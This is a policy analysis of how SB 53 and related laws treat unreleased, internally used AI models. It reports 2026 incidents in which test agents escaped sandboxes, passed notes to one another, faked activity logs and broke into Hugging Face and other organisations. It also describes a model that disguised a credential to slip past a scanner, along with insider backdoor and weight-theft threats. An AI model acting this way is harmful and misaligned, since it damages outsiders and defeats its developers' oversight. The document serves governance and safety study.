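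A company could have reasons to overstate or understate its figures. High figures may impress investors, while low ones may keep a model below a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The current figures show that unreleased models can affect what a company builds next, though they do not show runaway progress.

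### Insiders and thieves

A malicious employee may be able to do more harm with an internal model than a customer could with a released one. Far fewer people could misuse a model before release, but some of them may have a version that refuses no requests and can reach the company's servers. Stix and colleagues leave this threat outside their main scenarios but list several forms it could take. An employee could use the model directly for an attack or tamper with the training data for its successor. Tampering could create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that activates under certain conditions, and several generations of models might inherit it after the employee had left.

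An employee could also make a model serve the employee's own interests by changing a few lines of its standing instructions. Stix and colleagues cite a comparable case in a public product, Grok 3, which at one point reportedly had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An engineer at xAI apparently confirmed the reports. Outsiders would be less likely to discover such a change in a model they could not use. Kwon and Casper add that an employee could cause harm by accident, through badly written instructions.

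A foreign state, terrorist group or competitor that stole the weights could run the model without the company's monitoring. An intruder might also leave the weights in place and secretly run the model on the company's own computers. Transformer raises the possibility that an insider could use a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government.

Kwon and Casper argue that unreleased models are especially attractive targets for theft because they may be more capable than anything on sale. Protecting them could mean keeping development computers off the internet, restricting access, monitoring staff and checking suppliers. These measures cost money and slow down work, which gives a company racing its competitors a reason to delay them. By April 2025, 20 companies had signed commitments that included protecting unreleased weights, but a commitment does not show how well a company's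 security works. The argument about theft is based on motive and opportunity, not on a known theft of an unreleased frontier model.

### Checks that go out of date

Kwon and Casper argue more broadly that AI laws target dangers such as loss of human control but do little about internal use, where those dangers are most likely to appear. They identify three gaps: laws may be unclear about whether they cover internal use, they may require checks only at particular moments, and regulators may not know which internal models exist or what they can do.

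The second gap is that small changes to a model can add up without being disclosed, even if a law clearly covers internal use and the company reports honestly. In their example, a company assesses a model in January. Throughout February, engineers retrain it daily, connect it to new tools and change how staff use it. By March, its capabilities may be substantially different. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the company set its own criteria for which changes require disclosure, so it might treat each one as too small to disclose.

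Suppose a company changes a model every day in February, each change makes it 1% better at some dangerous task, and the company reassesses the model after any improvement of 10%. If engineers compare each version with the previous day's, they will never reassess it, even though it will be about 32% better by 28 February (1.01^28 ≈ 1.32). They will reassess it on 10 February if they instead compare each version with the one they assessed in January. The choice of baseline can therefore matter as much as the threshold.

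The quarterly summaries do not fully solve this problem, because a summary sent in March could describe only January's results. The EU's Code of Practice is more responsive, because it requires new evaluations after certain changes in computing power or in what a model can access. A company must also update its Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gains new tools. But the company still judges whether it has reasonable grounds to think the changes have undermined its earlier safety case.

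Splitting a model into variants for different teams makes the problem worse. Stix and colleagues warn that employees may reuse these variants without checking them and unknowingly spread harmful code. Evaluators who assessed only the original would learn little about a copy with different training and permissions.

Kwon and Casper's example is hypothetical, but retraining a model and giving it new tools are ordinary parts of development. The example also shows a weakness in proposals for a single early report, because a report published on the first day of internal use could be out of date within weeks, just like an assessment made in January. Frequent changes are a reason to repeat assessments, but they do not show who should receive the results.

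### From risk to public disclosure

Even if the greatest dangers arise before release, the case for telling the public about them also depends on whether publication would reduce those dangers, or serve some other purpose, better than a confidential report to the government would. Other industries offer more precedent for telling regulators early than for telling the public. For example, Stix and colleagues note that an American company that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical will not pose an unreasonable risk.

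A developer could publish a model's permissions and explain how staff monitor it, although it couldn't report aims the model had hidden from it. Outside researchers could then say whether reviewing 50 cases a week, for example, seemed enough for 30,000 agents. The threat of theft, however, is a reason to disclose less, at least about models whose safeguards are unfinished.

The scenario about concentrated power gives the strongest reason to inform the public. If officials come to depend on a company's models, a confidential report to them may be a poor check on the company. Legislators, journalists and voters can object only if they know that something is happening.

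Kwon and Casper give a more general reason for the public to care: internal use determines which models a company later releases, and how soon. This is true, but research shapes future products in any industry, and companies do not usually have to publish it. The argument is stronger when internal use can directly harm outsiders. Writing in Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such harm to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can cause this kind of harm. People at risk from internal use have a good claim to know that it is taking place, even if they do not need the technical details.

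Stix and colleagues give the best argument against publishing detailed information. They recommend giving selected government agencies detailed information about internal models, but the public "minimal or only high-level information", partly to avoid fuelling a race. If a company announced that an unreleased model had doubled the speed of its research, competitors might cut their own testing to catch up, which could increase the danger that publication was meant to reduce.

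This objection is strong against publishing a detailed report on each new model but weaker against publishing general information. Stix and colleagues would let companies tell the public about their safety thresholds, oversight boards and procedures. The frameworks published under SB 53 already include some of this information. The remaining disagreement is over facts about actual use, such as how much research AI performs, what permissions it has and how often monitoring blocks it. Anthropic has published such figures for its models as a group, without reporting on each unreleased model separately.

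Keeping the details confidential also works only if the government can check and act on what it receives. Even if it can, the public has another reason to want general information, because governments and companies are debating whether to slow AI development. People cannot judge those proposals well without knowing how quickly it is moving. Anthropic made this argument when it released its August figures, saying that "the public needs more information" (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The company plans to publish such figures regularly, but it can still choose what to measure and when to stop.

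## What unreleased models have done, and which duties applied

Between April and July 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of at least four other organisations. Some were never intended for release, and others were versions of commercial models running without their usual safeguards. The companies disclosed the break-ins themselves. A California official said the best-known break-in did not have to be reported to the state.

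### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet.

The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. According to OpenAI's technical report, they escaped through an internal service that supplied them with software. They then found login credentials that people had left exposed online and used these to enter Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test.

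The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and launched part of the attack from it. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, and its account describes no physical injury.

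An internal-only research model did most of this. It was a prototype about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and only a small number of staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with reduced safeguards. Its agents repeated one of the attacks and copied private data into a public dataset.

In its first statement in July, OpenAI called the more capable model "pre-release", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The term suggested that OpenAI planned to release the model. In August, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had never intended to. Either way, a model that no third party can use is not deployed under SB 53.

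It is harder to say when OpenAI knew. During training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the software service, and by 26 May they had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the software service. They took it offline and repaired it, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.

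Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the notes or understand their significance. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, and told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack four days after the disclosure.

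The account of what OpenAI knew in May comes largely from OpenAI. The company invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but their work covered only 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local.

### A result posted to GitHub

On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its role at Hugging Face, OpenAI described another incident involving an unreleased model (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The model was designed to work by itself for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

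During an internal evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox's restrictions and then posted its method on GitHub.

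The known harm was the loss of a confidential research result, since nobody reported a break-in at another company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited the unreleased model's method, including one that Claude Opus 4.7, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, produced when another company tested it.

OpenAI described a second case, in which the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automated scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. It disclosed this in its comments to the user.

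After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests and a monitor that could stop a session, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI gave no date for the GitHub posting, but Transformer estimates that at least ten weeks passed before the company disclosed it. Staff had closed the submission quickly, so they must have known about it for most of that time. The public heard about the model's success in mathematics about two months before it heard about these failures.

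### Three organisations in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

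Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. Its reasoning showed that it recognised the company as real, but it continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials it obtained this way to get further into a security company's infrastructure. Early in its reasoning, the model acknowledged that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded it was in a simulation.

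The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. It was the only one of the three models that Anthropic describes as internal, and the only one to stop for this reason. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents, since the models were working on different tasks.

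The earliest incidents took place in April, but Anthropic does not date each one, so some of the Opus 4.7 runs may have happened before that model's release. The company began its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. At least one break-in therefore went undetected for about three months.

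### Government sites and a slower disclosure

Other cases also reached the public late. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. A June incident at a Medicare portal also came to light in September. Mission Local describes a case from May in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed that case when Reuters linked the company to it in September.

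The table compares the three cases that the companies have described in most detail.

| Case | Models involved | Known harm | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Internal-only research model; GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards | Break-in; stolen code, credentials and limited data | Early signs in late May; connection made on 20 July | Attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
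| GitHub | Unreleased long-horizon model | Confidential research result made public | Soon after it happened, apparently by mid-May | 20 July |
| Anthropic's tests | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Break-ins at three organisations | 24 July | 30 July |

### Testing and everyday use

These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone outside the company can use it. They are weaker evidence about internal deployment in the usual sense, where staff rely on a model for everyday work. Anthropic's three incidents and the attack on Hugging Face happened during evaluations, as did the GitHub posting, although staff were already making limited use of the model involved in that posting. The warning signs at OpenAI in May came from training runs.

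The difficulty of the tests partly explains the conduct. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it kept looking for other ways to get the answer when it could not solve a task. Staff often give a model easier work, and they may notice sooner when it starts doing something other than that work.

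But the long-horizon model sometimes misbehaved in everyday use. OpenAI replayed some of those internal sessions with the new monitoring in place, and the monitoring missed a few actions, all of which OpenAI judged low severity. In one, the model explored other machines in its user's area and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to colleagues. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

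A disclosure duty that began only once employees relied on a model for ordinary work could have missed the research model at Hugging Face, because that model was still mainly a subject of research. SB 53's duty to report incidents avoids this problem because it covers any frontier model at any stage, but it is limited by its definition of an incident.

The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7 also shows that a released model can still have unsafe versions. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its tests. If so, customers did not have access to the versions that caused the harm, but readers of a transparency report on the commercial version might learn little about the version the company was testing.

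OpenAI's internal monitoring had similar gaps. Before July, the company focused on monitoring its staff's coding agents and paid less attention to research runs. It estimates that the system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

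SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Two of the four require death or bodily injury. The table applies all four to the best-documented cases, based on a reading of the act's text. The only known official position on any of these cases concerns Hugging Face.

| Kind of incident | Hugging Face | GitHub | Anthropic's tests |
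|---|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of a model's weights, causing death or injury | No: no reported injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No: harm far below the catastrophic level | No | No |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | No: control lost, but no reported injury | No: no reported injury | No: no reported injury |
| Deceiving the developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Possible deception, but little sign of catastrophic risk | No sign of deceiving Anthropic |

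At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mackenzie Arnold, quoted earlier by Transformer, thought the attack seemingly would not qualify under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

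The first three kinds are fairly clear. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but its account describes no injury. The financial cost of the attack is unknown, but nothing in the account suggests damage close to a billion dollars.

The deception clause is harder to apply. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI reports that the agents also forged administrator credentials. Exploiting a security flaw is not necessarily deceptive, but falsifying a log is, and it could interfere with a developer's monitoring.

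The act's exclusion applies only to deception, and only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED describes it more broadly, saying the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was meant to test whether models could attack software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Some of the conduct in May also happened during training on ordinary tasks. One agent tried to break into the software service because it could not reach files it needed to complete a spreadsheet.

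The exclusion fits the case of Anthropic's Mythos much better. KQED reports that a researcher challenged an early version of the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the challenge and found a way onto the wider internet. Any deception it used to get out would have been at least partly a response to the challenge.

For the Hugging Face attack, the hardest requirement to meet is that the deception show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control can both count towards catastrophic risk, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. But the risk must be of mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage. The agents were looking for test answers and caused much less harm than that.

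A developer could therefore defend a decision not to report, but the opposite reading is also reasonable. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their detailed findings, though he may have received information privately. His statement was not a court ruling, and the state could reconsider its position. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack.

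The GitHub model's attempt to disguise a credential raises the same question on a smaller scale. The model deliberately misled an automated control while telling its user what it was doing. Even if that counts as deceiving the developer, recovering someone else's solution is weak evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's models were mostly mistaken about whether their surroundings were real, and Anthropic found no case of them deliberately trying to escape.

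Probing a Medicare portal would also be reportable only if it met one of the same four definitions, even though the site belongs to the government. Those definitions include neither access to a website nor the theft of ordinary data.

### When the deadline would have begun

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. If the deception at OpenAI was reportable, the deadline depends on which event counts as discovery. Counting from the internal team's observation around 26 May, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, the report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

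The earlier date would have been more useful to potential victims, but it is harder to defend. In May, the team had seen agents passing notes and reaching the internet without permission, but may have had no evidence of deception or catastrophic risk. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, so it does not need to finish its investigation before filing. But it must still recognise that what it has found fits one of the definitions.

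The broader definitions in the July 2025 text of SB 53 might have covered the Hugging Face attack more easily. For example, the cost of repairing compromised systems might have counted as property damage from a loss of control. Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident.

### Duties that applied without a reportable incident

Even if no incident report was due, OpenAI and Anthropic, as large frontier developers, still had to follow their own published frameworks, including the parts on internal use and incident response. For example, if a developer promised in its framework to stop a test when models escaped their restrictions, letting the test continue could breach the act. Whether OpenAI broke such a promise would depend on the wording of its framework and on what its staff knew.

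The companies also had to give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A summary from OpenAI for April to June could have included the notes and internet access, but only if the company had covered them in such an assessment.

The act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. This duty applies whether or not a model has been released, but it does not require developers to volunteer information. OpenAI could announce in May that a model had solved a mathematical problem without disclosing that the model had evaded its restrictions, unless the omission made a statement about risk misleading.

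Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have submitted its own account to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office would not have been required to treat the incident as reportable.

According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that does not establish whether it filed a report under SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public might not learn of a voluntary filing. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report annually to the Legislature and the Governor on the incidents it has reviewed, but only with anonymous information combined across cases.

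Other American laws have specific triggers. CNA explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require notification when certain kinds of personal data are exposed, and federal rules cover some health and financial information. A model's misconduct may trigger none of these duties if it exposes no such data and is not material to investors.

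An organisation that suffers a break-in may therefore have to disclose it even when the developer whose model caused it does not have to. This arrangement worked poorly in Anthropic's cases, because the two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. If the production data included personal information, the victim could not have notified anyone until Anthropic found the problem.

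In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face, although it remains disputed whether the EU AI Act covers the internal research model.

### Two models that OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case for duties that begin at release, because it had a planned release date. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

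OpenAI owed no transparency report on the model under SB 53, as long as no third party had access that counted as deployment. Cancelling a release does not create a duty to report either, even when the reason is safety. The report on the earlier GPT-6 Astra does not cover this model, which is a different version.

If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, it still had to include that assessment in a summary to the state. Whether it also had to file an incident report depends on what happened in the tests. A model can exceed its authorised limits without deceiving the developer, and the act excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

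SB 53 can therefore produce less public information about a model that a developer considers too risky to release than about one it considers safe enough to sell. One reason for this is that customers aren't exposed to an unreleased model. But the developer can still use the model internally, and withholding it gives outsiders no way to check what restrictions remain.

OpenAI's mathematics model raises a different question because OpenAI has released the model's work but not the model itself. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

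On a natural reading of SB 53, publishing these manuscripts did not deploy the model. Readers can study and copy the proofs, but that does not let them use or modify the model that produced them. Publication therefore did not require a transparency report, whether OpenAI published one manuscript or 722. The same would be true if a company sold drug designs or software produced by a model it kept to itself.

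Giving outside mathematicians access to the model could change the answer, depending on whether they mainly evaluated it or used it for their own research.

The manuscripts show that an unreleased model can affect work outside its developer on a large scale without triggering a public report on the model. Success in mathematics does not establish a catastrophic risk, however. The long-horizon model that posted to GitHub also became known for mathematics, but this does not show that it wrote the manuscripts.

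### How long models stay inside the company

If a duty began at internal use instead of release, it would apply earlier by the length of time between the two. For recent models, the available dates mostly give only a minimum for that time.

| Model | Earliest date known | First announced outside access | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal access on 24 February 2026 | 7 April | 42 days, but some partners had access earlier |
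| GPT-6 Astra | In existence by 7 August 2026 | 3 September | At least 27 days |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | GitHub incident apparently by 11 May 2026 | None by 20 July | At least 10 weeks |
| Research model in the Hugging Face attack | In tests by 26 June 2026 | None; stopped on 25 July | At least 29 days inside the company |

The start dates for these periods have different bases. Anthropic gave the date it opened Mythos Preview to staff. Astra's start date is when OpenAI first publicly discussed the model's possible cyber capabilities, so internal use may have begun earlier or later. OpenAI was testing another model from the same family by 19 July, but that model had different later training, so its date cannot be used for Astra. The dates for the other two OpenAI models come from accounts of things that went wrong.

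Four models are too few to establish a typical period, and they are not a random sample. GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI, which suggests that development has sometimes taken longer. Companies may also now release some models faster while keeping others internal indefinitely.

For models that are released quickly, an earlier public report might give outsiders only a few extra weeks, but those weeks could matter. The attack on Hugging Face took place over three days, and an agent left the first note for others on 12 May, 60 days before the first break-in on 11 July.

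They are also short compared with SB 53's quarterly schedule. If OpenAI assessed Astra in August and sent the state a summary of that assessment at the end of September, the summary would arrive almost four weeks after the first announced outside users got the model. If a company never releases a model, no later transparency report will fill in what the summaries left out.

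## Whether confidential reports to government are enough

If a developer never releases a model, internal-use summaries may be the only regular account of the model's risks that leaves the company. In California, these summaries go to one state office, which must keep them confidential. This arrangement is meant to inform officials about internal risks without informing competitors or attackers. Whether it works depends on how much the office can learn from a summary and what it can do with that information.

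### The case for telling only officials

A company can be more open in a confidential report than in a public one. Suppose its staff find that an internal coding agent can switch off part of the system that monitors it, and they need six weeks to fix the fault. The company would have good reason to redact this from a public report, and readers would learn only that it had withheld something about security. In a confidential report, it could name the model, describe the fault and say when it expected to finish the repair.

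Officials can use some information better than the public can. If several companies' unreleased models were gaining the same dangerous ability in biology, health officials could prepare before any of the models was released. An office that receives reports from every large developer can notice such a pattern, while each company sees mainly its own models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law's yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop" that goes beyond a single check at launch.

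The break-ins of 2026 only partly support this argument. Anthropic checked its own tests because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in, and it found three more break-ins. If OpenAI had told California in June that its agents had reached the internet, the state could have warned other developers weeks earlier without naming OpenAI. But SB 53 sets out no procedure for such warnings, and without a warning, a confidential report would not have prompted Anthropic to check.

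### What California's office can do with a summary

According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to personnel with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from California's public-records law. The exemption has no end date, so it still applies after a company releases a model or stops using it.

Incident reports are exempt too, but the act lets the office and the Attorney General send them, along with reports from employees, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Legislators may therefore see incident reports, possibly redacted, that the public cannot (CalMatters, 2025). Kwon and Casper cite this clause as a way for officials to share what they receive about internal use, but its wording covers only incident and employee reports, not internal-use summaries.

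It is unclear whether the omission amounts to a ban. No provision forbids the office from sharing a summary, and "personnel" need not mean only its own staff. A lawyer investigating a false summary for the Attorney General would clearly need to see it. But legislators left the summaries off the list of what officials may pass on, so a cautious official would probably not share them. In that case the Attorney General, who alone can seek penalties, may never read them.

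The act also doesn't require the office to do anything with a summary, such as review it, reply to it or ask for a better one, although the office must review the incident reports that developers submit. The only regulations the act expressly lets the office adopt would recognise federal rules as a substitute for the state's incident reporting, and they would not set out what a summary must contain.

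The annual reports that begin in January 2027 will not fill the gap either. The office must report on incidents and the Attorney General on employees' reports, but neither has to mention internal-use summaries. Legislators may not learn how many summaries were submitted, although a count alone would reveal no secrets.

### The first year

The office's reporting system was not ready when the law took effect. Early in 2026, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* told company lawyers that developers should use the contact details on the office's website until an official system appeared. By May, developers could file both incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure online portal, according to Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The page repeats the act's wording on when summaries are due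 but offers no template for them, though the portal itself may ask for particular details.

Little else about the system appears to be public. The missing details seem to include which schedule each developer chose, how many summaries have arrived, whether any developer has filed late, how many officials read the filings, and whether those officials have the training to judge a technical risk assessment.

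The office probably receives few filings. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. Together they would submit 20 to 32 summaries a year if they all filed quarterly, or five to eight if they all chose to file yearly. A small team could read that many closely, so the staff's expertise is likely to matter more than its size.

The office has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who joined it after contributing to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, published on 10 November 2026. The report describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. The report's contributors know the field well, and some have since joined organisations with a stake in it,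 including a writer now at Anthropic and an adviser now at OpenAI.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early choices, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials sort information about incidents, to shape its approach for years. They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research, a danger that would first appear in internal use.

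The government has few ways to check internal-use summaries. SB 53 gives the state no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary, test the model or send in an auditor. The Attorney General can investigate a suspected violation, but needs some reason to suspect one.

Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law after a month in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By November the law had been in force for more than ten months, but outsiders still could not judge this part of it because they could not see how it was working.

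### Claims that officials cannot check

Kwon and Casper object that an office that has only summaries must take the company's word for them. The law does not require companies to send the test data, methods or logs that a specialist would need to check the conclusions.

Suppose a company's summary states that a model attempted sabotage in two of 1,000 tests and that the company considers the risk low. An official cannot tell from this whether the tests were difficult, whether the model realised it was being tested, or whether staff set aside an earlier run with worse results. This matters even if the company is honest, because an honest safety team can still design a poor test.

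A detailed report lets a qualified reader challenge the company's reasoning, which a short summary might leave out. METR could criticise the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because the company had set it out.

Kwon and Casper also argue that officials cannot ask about a model they do not know exists. Regulators normally establish that the law covers an activity, then demand information, assess it and enforce the rules. With a purely internal model, they may never take that first step, because only the company knows how much computing power it used to train the model and what the model can do.

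This objection is weaker for well-known companies. Officials already know that OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, so they could ask each company to list every frontier model its staff use, even if they don't know any of the models' names. California's office can ask but has no express power to require an answer. New York's new office might be able to obtain such a list, but it would still have to find out whether it was complete.

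Confidentiality does not prevent officials from checking reports. Kwon and Casper point out that Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work inside American nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data. Bank and medicines regulators also handle confidential information. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to withhold evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

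Other assessments of SB 53 disagree about how much this matters. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the act against ten principles from one framework for governing AI. It gives the act low marks for accountability and governance, partly because the act requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient".

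*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against telling companies which safeguards to use, but a weaker one for leaving their claims unchecked. A rule that let officials see the assessment behind a summary would not prescribe any technical method, so it would not go out of date when methods changed.

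### Employees and false statements

Employees may have information that officials lack. SB 53 protects safety staff who report to a federal authority or the Attorney General. This protection also applies when staff have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act. A safety researcher who knows that a summary misrepresents an assessment can therefore report it without having to show that the model is dangerous.

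If an employee shows in court that making such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for concerns, give monthly updates to anyone who raises one, and generally inform officers and directors every quarter.

Kwon and Casper note that this still depends on an employee recognising a problem, understanding that it matters legally and risking their career. An omission from a summary is especially hard to notice, because a few lawyers or policy staff may prepare the filing and the engineers who use the omitted model may never see what was filed.

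Amendments in September 2025 removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Yet outside firms do some of the most sensitive work, such as supplying the environment for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Employees outside the safety team are better placed than contractors because SB 53 leaves intact their right to report violations under California's general whistleblower law. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower rules in New York's act as it stood in January 2026.

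The ban on materially false or misleading statements gives employees something definite to report. It applies to the summaries because it isn't limited to public documents. It could also cover some omissions. For example, a company would be making a false statement if it wrote that none of its internal models could help with a serious cyberattack when one of them could. A violation would be harder to prove if the company only left that model out of a list of examples.

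In the same September amendments, legislators weakened the ban by adding the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the new maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company could be penalized for each violation, and the publicity might hurt more than the fines. But the Attorney General would first have to discover that a confidential statement was false, and would probably need an employee's help to do so.

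### Registration and outside audits

New York's disclosure statement tells the state which companies are covered, but not which models they run. Kwon and Casper think this partly addresses the problem of unknown developers, and note that the version they examined required companies to renew the statement every two years. But most companies that have to register are already well known. Only large developers have to register, so the rule would miss the developer that is hardest to find, a well-funded company with little revenue.

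An outside audit is a more direct way to check a company's summary. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read the test results behind the summary and repeat some of the tests. The auditor could also compare the summary with the company's records of large training runs, which might reveal a model the company had left out.

California has begun to prepare for such audits. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required them for the largest developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September 2026 he signed two laws that regulate auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

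Requiring developers to use these auditors is a further step. On 18 September, Newsom asked for advice on independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file under state law, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The risk assessments presumably include the internal-use summaries.

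Two months later, the resulting state report recommended compulsory independent testing and verification at every stage from training to deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The agency that wrote it had consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries. The recommendation suggests that the state does not consider unverified reports sufficient. However, the break-ins of 2026 prompted the review, so the recommendation does not show that the summaries had proved poor.

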